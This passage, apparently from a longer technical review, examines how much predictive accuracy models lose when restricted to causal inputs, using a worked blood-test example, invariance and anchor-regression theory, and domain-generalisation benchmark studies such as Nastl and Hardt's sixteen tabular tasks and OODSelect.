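None of these comparisons includes a frontier model, so none measures how far the tested models are from the frontier. Madsen and colleagues calculate that their concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, but that figure doesn't measure how much accuracy such a model would lose without the residual.

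Gao and colleagues rule out building frontier models with their method. They hope to build a model as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and to look in it for circuits that also occur in larger networks. They have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two. In early tests, they changed one component of the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The ordinary model keeps its full accuracy, but the sparse model is an explanation added afterwards, which people have to check against what the ordinary model does.

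## What a model loses by using only causes

The gaps so far have come from restricting a model's form. A causal restriction instead removes some of its inputs, which may be among the best predictors. A doctor who could consider only the causes of a disease would have to ignore every symptom. More training data would not help, because the causes don't contain all the information that the symptoms do.

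### Why the effects of the target help

When new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the most accurate model uses the target's whole Markov blanket (its causes, its effects and the effects' other causes). *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) therefore describes the blanket as the optimal set of inputs for prediction. In the earlier lung disease example, a model restricted to causes could use smoking as an input, but not the cough or the cold.

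The blanket has exactly this make-up under a condition called faithfulness, which requires every independence in the data to follow from the causal graph (*Causality-based Feature Selection*, 2019). This rules out influences that happen to cancel each other exactly. *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues, 2010) adds that no definition of a relevant input suits every learning method and every measure of error. For instance, a method that fits only straight lines may gain nothing from an effect that has a U-shaped relationship with the target.

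A small example shows how much the effects can matter. Let

Y = X₁ + e
X₂ = Y + u

For example, X₁ could be a person's exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a disease, and X₂ a blood test result that changes with the disease. The term e is everything else that affects severity, and u is the test's measurement error. X₁, e and u are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model's error here means its average squared prediction error.

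The causal model predicts X₁. It misses by e, so its error is 1. The full model also has the test result. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals e + u, which is the missing quantity plus an equal amount of noise, so the best guess for e is half of that difference. The full model therefore predicts

X₁ + (X₂ − X₁)/2 = (X₁ + X₂)/2

It misses by (e − u)/2, so its error is 0.5. The causal restriction has doubled the error.

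Even a model that used only the blood test would have an error of 0.67, lower than that of the model that used only the cause. A more precise test would widen the gap. If the variance of u were 0.01, the full model's error would be about 0.01, a hundredth of the causal model's.

The whole gap is approximation error, so it is the same for a thousand patients as for a billion. Readability does not explain the gap either, since the full model averages two numbers and is easy to read.

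### When the blood test changes

Now suppose that the laboratory switches to a cheaper test whose measurement error has variance v, and nobody refits the model. The full model's error becomes

(1 + v)/4

The causal model's error stays at 1, so it has the lower error only when v exceeds 3, which would require the typical size of the measurement error to grow by more than 73%.

A miscalibrated test would have a similar effect. If every result were too high by t, the full model's error would be 0.5 + t²/4, and the causal model would be more accurate once t exceeded about 1.4.

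The worst of these changes reverses the scale, so that high results now mean mild disease. The full model's error rises to 3.5, compared with 2 for predicting the average severity for everyone.

In all these cases, the error rises because the weights are outdated, not because the model uses the blood test. Refitting would bring the full model's error to v/(1 + v), which is always below 1, with the cheaper test, and back to 0.5 with the reversed scale. The case for leaving out the test is therefore strongest when new labels are slow or expensive to collect.

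Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, analysed almost the same example, except that the strength of the link between the target and its effect varies across settings. If this strength averages zero, the causal model is on average at least as accurate as a model fitted to the pooled data. If the average is not zero, they guarantee this only when the strength varies enough.

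In the blood-test example, let X₂ = kY + u, where k differs between hospitals with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The model fitted at k = 1 has an average error of 0.5 + s²/2, so the causal model is more accurate on average only if s is greater than 1. If k is normally distributed, an s above 1 means that k is negative, which reverses the test's scale, in more than about 16% of hospitals. Keeping the test is therefore the better choice for someone who expects occasional modest changes.

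### The worst-case guarantee

The main theoretical argument for causal models is about worst-case error rather than average error. A model is minimax optimal if no other model has a lower maximum error over a stated set of distributions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues define an invariant set as a group of inputs whose relationship with the target is the same in every setting. They prove that the best model using only those inputs is minimax optimal over all distributions that preserve the relationship, however much the other inputs change. The target's direct causes form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on the target.

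In the example, the causal model's error is 1 whatever happens to the blood test. Any model that gives weight to the test has an error above 1 if the test results are replaced with random numbers, so no model can guarantee an error below 1.

The guarantee requires that the data include all the causal parents and that the mechanism producing the target stay the same. A new drug that makes the disease milder changes the equation for Y, which makes the causal model inaccurate too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the assumption that the relationship will hold in the new setting a strong one, and point out that nobody can test it on the training data.

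Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the causal model can be minimax optimal even for a small set of possible changes. The set only needs to include one intervention that makes the inputs independent of the unobserved influences on the target, such as replacing the blood-test results with random numbers.

That makes the result more general but also shows how cautious it is, because the minimax criterion ignores how likely the intervention is. Suppose a fraction p of hospitals report random results with the usual spread. The full model's error is 2 in those hospitals and 0.5 in the others, so its average error is lower than the causal model's as long as p is below one third. The minimax criterion would still rule out using the test even if p were one in a million.

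When the possible changes are limited, another model can have a lower worst-case error than the causal one. If the variance of the measurement error can rise no higher than 3, the minimax model gives the test a weight of 1/4 and exposure a weight of 3/4. Its error is 0.625 with the original test and at most 0.75 after the change, so it is more accurate than the causal model across the whole range.

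But the minimax model's advantage depends on setting the limit correctly. If the variance rises above 7, the causal model predicts more accurately. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a minimax model's worst-case error is no higher than the causal model's if the actual changes stay within the planned set, but can be higher if they don't.

They also show that knowing a causal relationship within the range of the training data is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention that pushes the inputs outside that range. A curve learned from people with low exposure can't be used to predict the effect of high exposure unless the analyst assumes something about the curve's shape, for example that it continues in a straight line.

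A model can sometimes use effects as inputs and still have the guarantee. The search method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tries different sets of inputs, keeps the sets for which the model's errors have the same distribution in every training setting, and picks the most accurate of those. If the blood test works the same way everywhere, this method can include it.

Invariant causal prediction tries to identify the causal parents and returns only the inputs common to all the sets that pass its invariance test. When all the training settings are identical, it returns no inputs. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using as much stable information as possible is not always best, with a counterexample in which a smaller stable set has the lower worst-case error.

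### Anchor regression as a dial

In practice, an analyst rarely knows how far the blood test might drift, but may have data from several laboratories that show how much it has varied. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use such data to choose a model between the most accurate one on the training data and the causal one. The method needs a variable A, the anchor, that comes from outside the system and records where the differences originate, such as which laboratory ran the test. It splits the model's errors into the part that A can predict and the remainder, and minimises

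average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)²

With γ = 0, the method fits only the variation within laboratories. With γ = 1, it is ordinary least squares. A higher γ penalizes the model more for being systematically too high in one laboratory and too low in another. As γ grows without limit, the model's coefficients approach the causal ones if A is a valid instrument, which means, roughly, that A affects the target only through the inputs and that A and the target share no hidden cause.

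Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those A produced in the training data and up to √γ times as large.

In the example, suppose half the results come from a laboratory whose readings are 1 too high and half from one whose readings are 1 too low. The weight on the test is then 1/(2 + γ), and the rest of the weight is on exposure.

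| γ | Weight on the test | Error on the training data | Error if a new laboratory reads 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited (causal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

γ = 9 gives the best protection against shifts of up to 3. It still gives the test a little weight, and it beats the causal model in both columns. The causal model beats least squares once the shift exceeds 2, but it beats the model with γ = 9 only once the shift exceeds about 4.5.

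Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that causal coefficients are often too conservative for prediction, because real changes are seldom arbitrarily large. Their tuning parameter lets the analyst choose how large a change to protect against, but every step from least squares towards the causal coefficients raises the error on the training distribution. The anchor also has to capture the relevant kind of change. Data from two laboratories that always agreed, for example, would not show how a third might differ.

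### When a cause is missing

All these comparisons assumed that the causal model has every cause of the target. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also tested a case in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the target and then shifts. A model with the true causal coefficient did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift, including zero. Its coefficient correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the input, but here the change came from the hidden variable, which also affects the target.

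Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that missing causes help to explain why causal models often fail to beat ordinary ones on real shifted data. Their main example is

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ and C₂ both cause Y, but the dataset doesn't contain C₁. X is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. If the dataset contained C₁, X would add nothing, and the causal model would be the best possible. Without C₁, X helps predict Y because X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise and can serve as a proxy for C₁.

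Let C₁, C₂ and both noise terms be independent with variance 1. A model fitted to C₂ alone predicts C₂ and has an error of 2. A model that also uses X adds (X + C₂)/2 to that prediction, which lowers the error to 1.5. The table shows what happens when the world changes but the weights stay the same.

| Change after training | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
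| Noise of variance 2 added to X | 2 | 2 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

The proxy hurts once the added noise has a variance above 2, just as the blood test hurt once it became too noisy. The last row, where the hidden cause shifts, has no counterpart in the earlier example. Y shifts with the hidden cause, but the model that uses only the observed cause has no input that reflects the change. The model with the proxy picks up part of it through X. The non-causal model is therefore more robust to this shift as well as more accurate on the original data. This does not contradict the minimax theorem, because the relationship between C₂ and Y is not invariant when C₁ can shift.

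Zuo and Wang fit each model to simulated data pooled from 60 settings, some with a shifted C₁ and others with extra noise in C₂ or X. Pooling lowers the weight on X from 0.5 to about 0.46. It also raises the noise variance above which the proxy makes predictions worse, from 2 to about 3.9.

No fixed choice of inputs is best for every change, so Zuo and Wang choose the inputs separately for each new setting:

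1. They fit one model for each candidate set of inputs, using the pooled training data.
2. For each training setting, they summarise the inputs, for example by their spreads and correlations, and record each model's error.
3. They train a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, to pick the model with the lowest error from the summary.
4. In a new setting, they compute the same summary from unlabelled cases and use the model that the rule picks.

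The method needs no causal graph. If X has become much noisier, we can detect this from its spread before seeing any outcomes. Across 60 test settings, the average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using the proxy and 3.38 for never using it. But with only five training settings for each kind of change and very noisy outcomes, the method did worse than always using the proxy, with an error of 2.80 compared with 2.49.

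Extra variation in C₁ makes X more useful and extra noise in X makes it less useful, but both can change the distribution of the observed inputs in exactly the same way. When they do, no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, so choosing correctly requires either some outcomes or outside knowledge about what has changed.

Zuo and Wang also applied their method to two real datasets. One contained hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as a separate setting and four weather variables as inputs. Invariant causal prediction found no acceptable set of inputs, so it predicted a constant, with an error of 47.4. Least squares had an error of 35.1 and the selection method 33.8. A more flexible model that adjusts all its weights to each day's weather summary had the lowest error, 30.4.

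The other dataset was the 2018 American Community Survey, with about 1.66 million people. The task was to predict the logarithm of income in states that were not in the training data. The table had 590 columns, too many to try every subset, so Zuo and Wang used a version that gives each column a weight between 0 and 1 depending on the state.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model that adjusts all its weights | 0.6134 |
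| Zuo and Wang's selection method | 0.6140 |
| Anchor regression | 0.6153 |
| Least squares | 0.6165 |

The selection method lowers error by about 0.4% compared with least squares. Zuo and Wang call the gains small, and the results varied by far more than 0.4% between groups of states. The comparison has no causal-only model, so it measures the benefit of adapting to each state, not how much accuracy a model loses by dropping non-causal inputs.

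For anchor regression, cross-validation chose γ = 1 for the bikes, which is ordinary least squares, and γ = 0.5 for incomes, which is on the other side of least squares from the causal end. Moving towards the causal solution did not improve predictions for the held-out training settings on either dataset.

### The claim that causality resolves the conflict

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that causality can soften or resolve the conflicts between accuracy and goals such as explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy. They say each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under certain changes, and conflicts arise when these requirements are incompatible. A causal graph shows which relationships a model should ignore and which it can keep. On explainability, they argue that opaque models rely on complicated correlations that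 may break under intervention, whereas causal models represent how inputs produce outcomes.

Part of the proposed solution is to judge models by how well they predict under interventions instead of on the original distribution. This is a good reason to choose a different model when interventions are what matter, but it doesn't recover the accuracy lost on the original distribution. In the blood-test example, the causal model's error there is still 1, compared with 0.5 for the full model. That loss also doesn't come from making the model explainable, because both models are simple sums that anyone can read.

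Binkyte and colleagues support their position with a simulation of hospital readmissions. In the simulation, age group, laboratory measurements, insurance type and hospital affect readmission. The data also include an image artefact that varies by hospital but does not affect readmission. The baseline is a logistic regression on age group, laboratory measurements, insurance type and the artefact. The causal model uses only laboratory measurements and hospital, and it is more accurate than the baseline and the three other methods, even on ordinary test data.

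This result does not necessarily contradict the Markov blanket argument, because only the causal model receives the hospital as an input. The other models have to infer it from the artefact. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the causal graph is what identifies the hospital as a legitimate input. But an analyst without a causal graph would probably also have used a hospital column if the table had one. A fair test of the restriction would include a model with all five variables. With 4,200 training cases, that model should be at least about as accurate as one with two.

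The "causal" model also leaves out two direct causes of readmission in the simulation, age group and insurance, because Binkyte and colleagues consider their influence unfair. That may be a good reason to exclude them, but the restriction is ethical rather than causal.

Readmission also has no effects among the inputs. Its Markov blanket therefore consists only of its causes, and a model with all four causes would lose no accuracy on the original distribution. The simulation does not cover cases where restricting a model to causes reduces accuracy even when every cause is in the data.

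It also does not test whether people can understand the models. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory measurements and hospital. Since the causal model has no other inputs, it automatically scores a perfect 1.0. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a sound evaluation would need human participants. The baseline, a logistic regression with four inputs, is already readable by the usual standards.

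The causal model came second on a hospital not included in training. The best method trained on several additional simulated hospitals with different artefacts and on altered copies of patients' insurance data, without using the full graph. Knowing that the hospital affects readmission is not enough to determine the effect of a hospital the model has never seen. Christiansen and colleagues describe this problem with inputs outside the training range.

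The graph still helps identify what could go wrong. Someone who knows that the blood test is an effect of the disease can foresee that a new laboratory might make the test misleading, while the link between exposure and disease would stay the same. Whether to drop the test depends on how large and how likely such a change is, which the graph doesn't show.

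## Whether causal models do better in new settings

A causal model gives up accuracy on familiar data to protect against losing accuracy when its inputs change. Theory guarantees that protection only under strict conditions, and experiments are needed to find out whether real datasets meet them. Researchers train models on data from one or more settings, such as a group of hospitals, and test them in a new setting. They call this problem domain generalisation. Below, home accuracy means accuracy on held-out data from the training settings, and away accuracy means accuracy in the new setting.

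### Early tests on images

An analyst can drop the columns of a table that aren't causes of the outcome, but a photograph has only pixels, so the training method has to determine which patterns to ignore. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, does this by comparing training settings. It tries to learn an internal representation of the images for which the same final classifier is best in every setting.

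The standard demonstration uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. A model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The colour agrees with the right answer 90% of the time in one training setting and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test setting. Suppose a model using only the shapes would be right 75% of the time. ERM on the pooled training data relies on colour, which is right 85% of the time there, and then scores 10% in the test setting. IRM can in principle detect that the link between colour and the right answer differs slightly between the two training settings, and ignore colour.

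Many similar methods followed, and their inventors often reported gains over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) objected that inconsistent experiments made these gains hard to trust. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, and ran nine algorithms on it under the same conditions. None of the specialised methods clearly beat a carefully implemented ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. Picking the settings that work best in the new environment already uses labels from that environment.

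*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still interprets DomainBed this way, attributing most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation. But *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for testing on one new setting at a time and for starting from pretrained networks. If a network has already seen many sketches in pretraining, sketches are not really a new setting for it. Scores have risen a lot since 2020, and *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that stronger pretraining might explain the rise.

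### Sixteen tasks with tables

IRM could fail on photographs only because it doesn't find the causal patterns in them. Tables allow a more direct test, because people can use existing research to pick out the causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses this approach for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, work, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with natural distribution shifts.

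The researchers sorted the inputs using published research, official guidance and a medical practitioner's advice. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. The larger "arguably causal" group also includes inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. They set an equally strict standard for anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the outcome.

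One task is to predict whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes, using models trained on people of one racial group and tested on others. Nastl and Hardt classed four of the 25 inputs as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Another 13 are only arguably causal, such as diet, exercise, current smoking and obesity. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease, strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have a reason to buy because of the cost of treatment. The other two fit none of these groups.

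Nastl and Hardt put the same tuning effort into every set of inputs, training 12 kinds of model on each, or 23 if the task had several training settings, and trying 50 configurations of each kind. The models included boosted trees, neural networks, IRM and other causal methods. They chose the configurations by home accuracy, without using labels from the new setting.

Models that used all the inputs had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in the settings they were trained in and in new ones. Models limited to arguably causal inputs were more accurate than those limited to causal inputs, also on all 16. In both comparisons, some of the differences may be ties because of sampling error, but neither limited set of inputs clearly beat the full set on any task.

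The margins varied widely. Nastl and Hardt chart the accuracies, and each chart's range runs from a constant guess to the best model. That range is a rough upper limit on how much accuracy could be lost through the choice of inputs.

| Task | New setting | Inputs: all / arguably causal / causal | Range of away accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 / 15 / 4 | 60–80% |
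| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 87–89% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 / 21 / 11 | 95–96% |
| Diabetes | People of other races | 25 / 17 / 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Sepsis | Different lengths of stay in intensive care | 40 / 39 / 5 | 92.4–92.8% |

Restricting models to causal inputs lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point for diabetes, but could lower it by many more for income. Much of the loss on income comes from the strict definition of a cause, which excludes education and occupation because income can also influence them. The four causal inputs are age, gender, race and place of birth. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal inputs were so uninformative that the models mostly predicted the more common answer.

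The minimax guarantee for causal models assumes that they have all the causes, and these models clearly didn't. The arguably causal inputs are a fairer test of the theory, although some of them may not be causes. Models given these inputs never clearly beat models given the full set either.

A smaller fall in accuracy in new settings could justify choosing a less accurate causal model, but accuracy fell less with the causal inputs on only one of the 16 tasks. That task was predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone and so had learned nothing that could fail in a new setting. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all the inputs than with the causal ones. On 15, it fell about as much with all the inputs as with the arguably causal ones.

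Adding effects of the outcome to the causal inputs raised accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had such effects, even though these should be the riskiest inputs to use there. Models that used only the effects did no better than a constant guess in the original setting, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. An input that is useless or misleading by itself can still help when combined with others. For example, knowing that a patient has a cold helps a doctor only if the doctor also knows about the patient's cough.

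### Could the sorting be wrong?

Nastl and Hardt expected that they had misclassified some inputs, so they varied which inputs they selected. They removed each causal input in turn, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random selections for each of 14 tasks. These and other extra tests used 468,000 models, in addition to the 42,000 for the main results.

Models using a selection of the features beat those using the full set on only one task, ASSISTments, where they predict whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt. They did better at new schools without the column for the skill involved, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly from school to school. But the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this exception doesn't favour causal models.

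Letting algorithms find the causes did not help. On the eight tasks with enough training settings, IRM and four similar approaches never did better than standard models with the arguably causal inputs. Software that infers causes from data found none in most tasks. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent of one another, did so in four of 14. The only cause PC identified for diabetes was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt class as an effect.

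Nastl and Hardt suggest that the full set of inputs succeeded perhaps because the settings differ only in how common each kind of person is. If people with identical records have the same chance of diabetes everywhere, the best prediction from the full record is also the same everywhere. Non-causal inputs such as year, state and marital status improved several of the models, probably as proxies for causes missing from the tables.

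The study's design makes such shifts likely. All the settings for a task come from one dataset, so the data on everyone usually come from the same survey or records system. In the blood-test example, this would mean moving to new patients but keeping the same laboratory. So the results are strong evidence about new populations but weaker evidence about new ways of measuring.

### When a shift exposes a spurious correlation

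In 2021, John Miller and colleagues described a pattern they called accuracy on the line. Across many models, those that were more accurate on data from the training setting also tended to be more accurate on data from a new setting, and the relationship was close to a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. Many people concluded that spurious correlations are rare in practice, since relying on one should raise a model's accuracy in the training setting and lower it in the new one.

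Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most benchmarks never break the correlations that ERM exploits, so they can't show whether a model depends on them. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, gives a condition for a benchmark to test this dependence: the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse in the new setting or become much weaker relative to the noise.

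Three models of the coloured digits could follow colour on none, half or all of the images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. Shape gives the correct label 75% of the time in every setting, and colour gives it 85% of the time in the training setting.

| Images on which the model follows colour | Home accuracy | Away, colour right 80% of the time | Away, colour right 60% | Away, colour right 10% |
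|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

If colour is still right 80% of the time in the new setting, the models that rely on it most are the most accurate in both settings. The benchmark then shows accuracy on the line, even though the test is meant to catch reliance on cues like colour. The ranking reverses once colour is right less than 75% of the time, because shape is right 75% of the time. For this to happen, colour has to become less useful than shape, the stable cue, but its correlation with the label need not change sign.

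A rising line therefore does not prove that models avoid relying on spurious cues. If the models also differ in skill, it does not prove that the cues still predict the label after the shift either. A better-trained network classifies shapes more accurately, which raises its accuracy both before and after the shift and can hide some reliance on colour.

The training settings also matter. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do badly on digits with a reversed colour cue when every training setting has the usual cue. When training included a second setting with the reversed cue, the worst accuracy came much closer to the typical accuracy. A benchmark can therefore hide this weakness if its training data include such a setting.

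Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line and are therefore misspecified as tests of spurious correlations. They list only a few well-specified ones. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets. The audit also covered Civil Comments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, where spurious correlations were a concern too. For future benchmarks, the team recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

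*OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) had already made a similar criticism, that most research concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift, in which new kinds of image appear. The paper distinguishes this from correlation shift, in which a cue such as colour changes its relation to the label.

The audit explains why IRM gains so little on DomainBed, which lacks the misleading correlations that IRM is designed to avoid. The audit examined image and text benchmarks, so it applies to Nastl and Hardt's tabular data only by analogy. But in their data too, the inputs that improve accuracy in the original setting also improve it in new ones.

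### Failures that an average can hide

Even if better models score higher on a dataset overall, they may do worse on many of its cases. Suppose that model A is right on 75% of ordinary photographs and 60% of night-time ones, while model B is right on 88% and 45%. If 30% of the photographs were taken at night, B is ahead overall, by 75.1% to 70.5%. Someone who chose a model for a night-time camera by overall accuracy would pick B, although A is more accurate at night.

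Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such cases. It works as follows:

1. They train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the home data.
2. For each example from the new setting, they record which models classify it correctly.
3. An optimiser selects a fixed number of examples so that home accuracy and accuracy on the selection have the lowest possible correlation across models.
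4. They check the correlation using other models, which played no part in the selection.

The table gives the largest selection in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Examples from the new setting | Largest selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
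| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The selection exceeds half the data only for the chest X-rays, where the correlation is 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the selected part. For the wildlife cameras, it falls from 0.89 on the full set to −0.77 on a selection of 1,000 images. Many of the rejected images, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, resemble the training data. The selected images include half-hidden animals and infrared pictures.

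An optimiser that searches for an unfavourable result will usually find one, so the result needs checking. It held for models that the optimiser had not used, and even for unrelated network designs, although the strength of the correlation changed for those designs. Randomly selected examples kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect isn't simply collecting hard cases.

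Label errors are still a possible explanation, besides spurious correlations. If some labels are wrong, the better models' predictions will tend to differ from them and be scored as errors. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified examples is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

According to the clinical records, 68% of patients in the selected X-rays had certain conditions of the lining of the lung, compared with 61% overall, and the share with support devices also differed. These differences fit a known failure in which a network learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Most of the datasets have no such records, though, and automatic descriptions of the selected images were unreliable.

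Better models can do worse on 77% of the X-rays and still do better on the whole set only if they are far ahead on the other 23%. OODSelect found such a split, but nobody knows whether a real hospital would ever receive only patients like those in the selected 77%. In one version of the paper's abstract, accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of averaging. The conference version has "can be", which is closer to what the experiments support.

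### How common are the harmful shifts?

The reply to DomainBed shows that spurious correlations can do damage that standard benchmarks miss, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If a researcher keeps only the datasets where the patterns ERM learns hurt its accuracy, or only the examples on which otherwise better models do worse, that selection determines how often the damage appears. Data chosen this way is useful for comparing methods when spurious correlations are harmful, but not for estimating how common that harm is.

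As in the blood-test example, a causal model is the better choice on average only if severe shifts are common enough. An analyst who chooses one needs either evidence that severe shifts are likely or a reason to care mainly about the worst case.

Ordinary benchmarks are also a selective sample of real-world shifts. They contain data that people happened to collect and label in a consistent format, which probably excludes many of the messiest changes. Nastl and Hardt mention a hospital that replaced its information system in 2008, after which models trained on its 2001 and 2002 records became much less accurate. Accuracy held up surprisingly well when researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. This grouping described the same information in a more stable way and didn't restrict the model to causes.

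Some standard datasets also contain harmful shifts, even when no one has selected examples to create them. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) responds to an earlier large study in which no trade-off between accuracy and robustness was ever observed. The paper's 2022 version reports inverse patterns on Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and on four of five other datasets. Such patterns can appear in a more varied set of models even if they don't appear in a narrower one. These results show that the trade-off does occur, although a handful of datasets can't establish how common it is.

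Nastl and Hardt conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to supply real datasets on which these techniques succeed. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model for a new population, because using all the inputs did at least as well on all 16 tasks, and using only the causal ones is known to reduce accuracy. The conclusion is less convincing when applied to safety, because testing a model without the dangerous shift can't establish that it would still predict well under that shift.

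The two papers led by Salaudeen provide only part of that evidence. They identify real data on which higher accuracy in the original setting is a poor guide to accuracy in a new one. But OODSelect's models differ mainly in architecture and training, and none is causal, so a weaker network's better results on the selected X-rays don't show that a causal model would also do better. Nastl and Hardt do cite promising results for a causally motivated method on Terra Incognita and on a version of PACS with spurious correlations built in.

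The choice also depends on which patients the errors affect. A hospital that wants the fewest mistakes overall may accept a correlation that helps on average, but one that must not fail patients with a particular condition may find it unacceptable. Finding the affected patients doesn't require a causal model. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* suggests that a hospital could use these subsets of patients to improve its existing model.

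### The cost of the wrong invariance

A method such as IRM can also do harm by requiring the wrong thing to stay constant. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three requirements, each of which suits a different causal structure:

- Among people with the same outcome, the features look alike in every setting. This suits features that are effects of the outcome.
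- Among people with the same features, the outcome is equally likely in every setting. This is IRM's requirement, and it suits features that are causes.
- The features have the same overall distribution in every setting.

A test that is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people in every hospital meets the first requirement. But if 20% of patients are sick in one hospital and 50% in another, a positive result means a 69% chance of disease in the first and 90% in the second. The test would therefore fail IRM's requirement, although its error rates are the same in both hospitals.

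The third requirement can be worse still. A perfect test would be positive for 20% of patients in one hospital and 50% in the other. Because these rates differ, a requirement meant to make the model reliable would exclude the test. Any prediction that is positive equally often in both hospitals must be wrong for at least 15% of patients, averaged across the two hospitals.

Behnam and Wang looked for this drawback in the coloured digits. The label determines the colour in these images, so they count the first requirement as correct and IRM's as wrong. They trained each method on 10,000 images and tested it on 5,000 in which the colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

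| Method | Requirement | Away accuracy, mean and spread over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| IRM | Same outcome for the same features | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE | Same features for the same outcome | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL (Behnam and Wang's method) | Chosen from the data | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

IRM scored below ERM, which Behnam and Wang attribute to IRM imposing the wrong invariance. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is about 6 points and its standard error, with five runs per method, is about 8. CIRCE, which imposes the supposedly correct requirement, scored lowest, almost exactly what a model that uses only colour would score. Behnam and Wang explain that its fixed penalty did not overcome the colour shortcut within the training budget they allowed. That is plausible, but the same could be true of IRM. Every method, including SaCRL, scored below chance.

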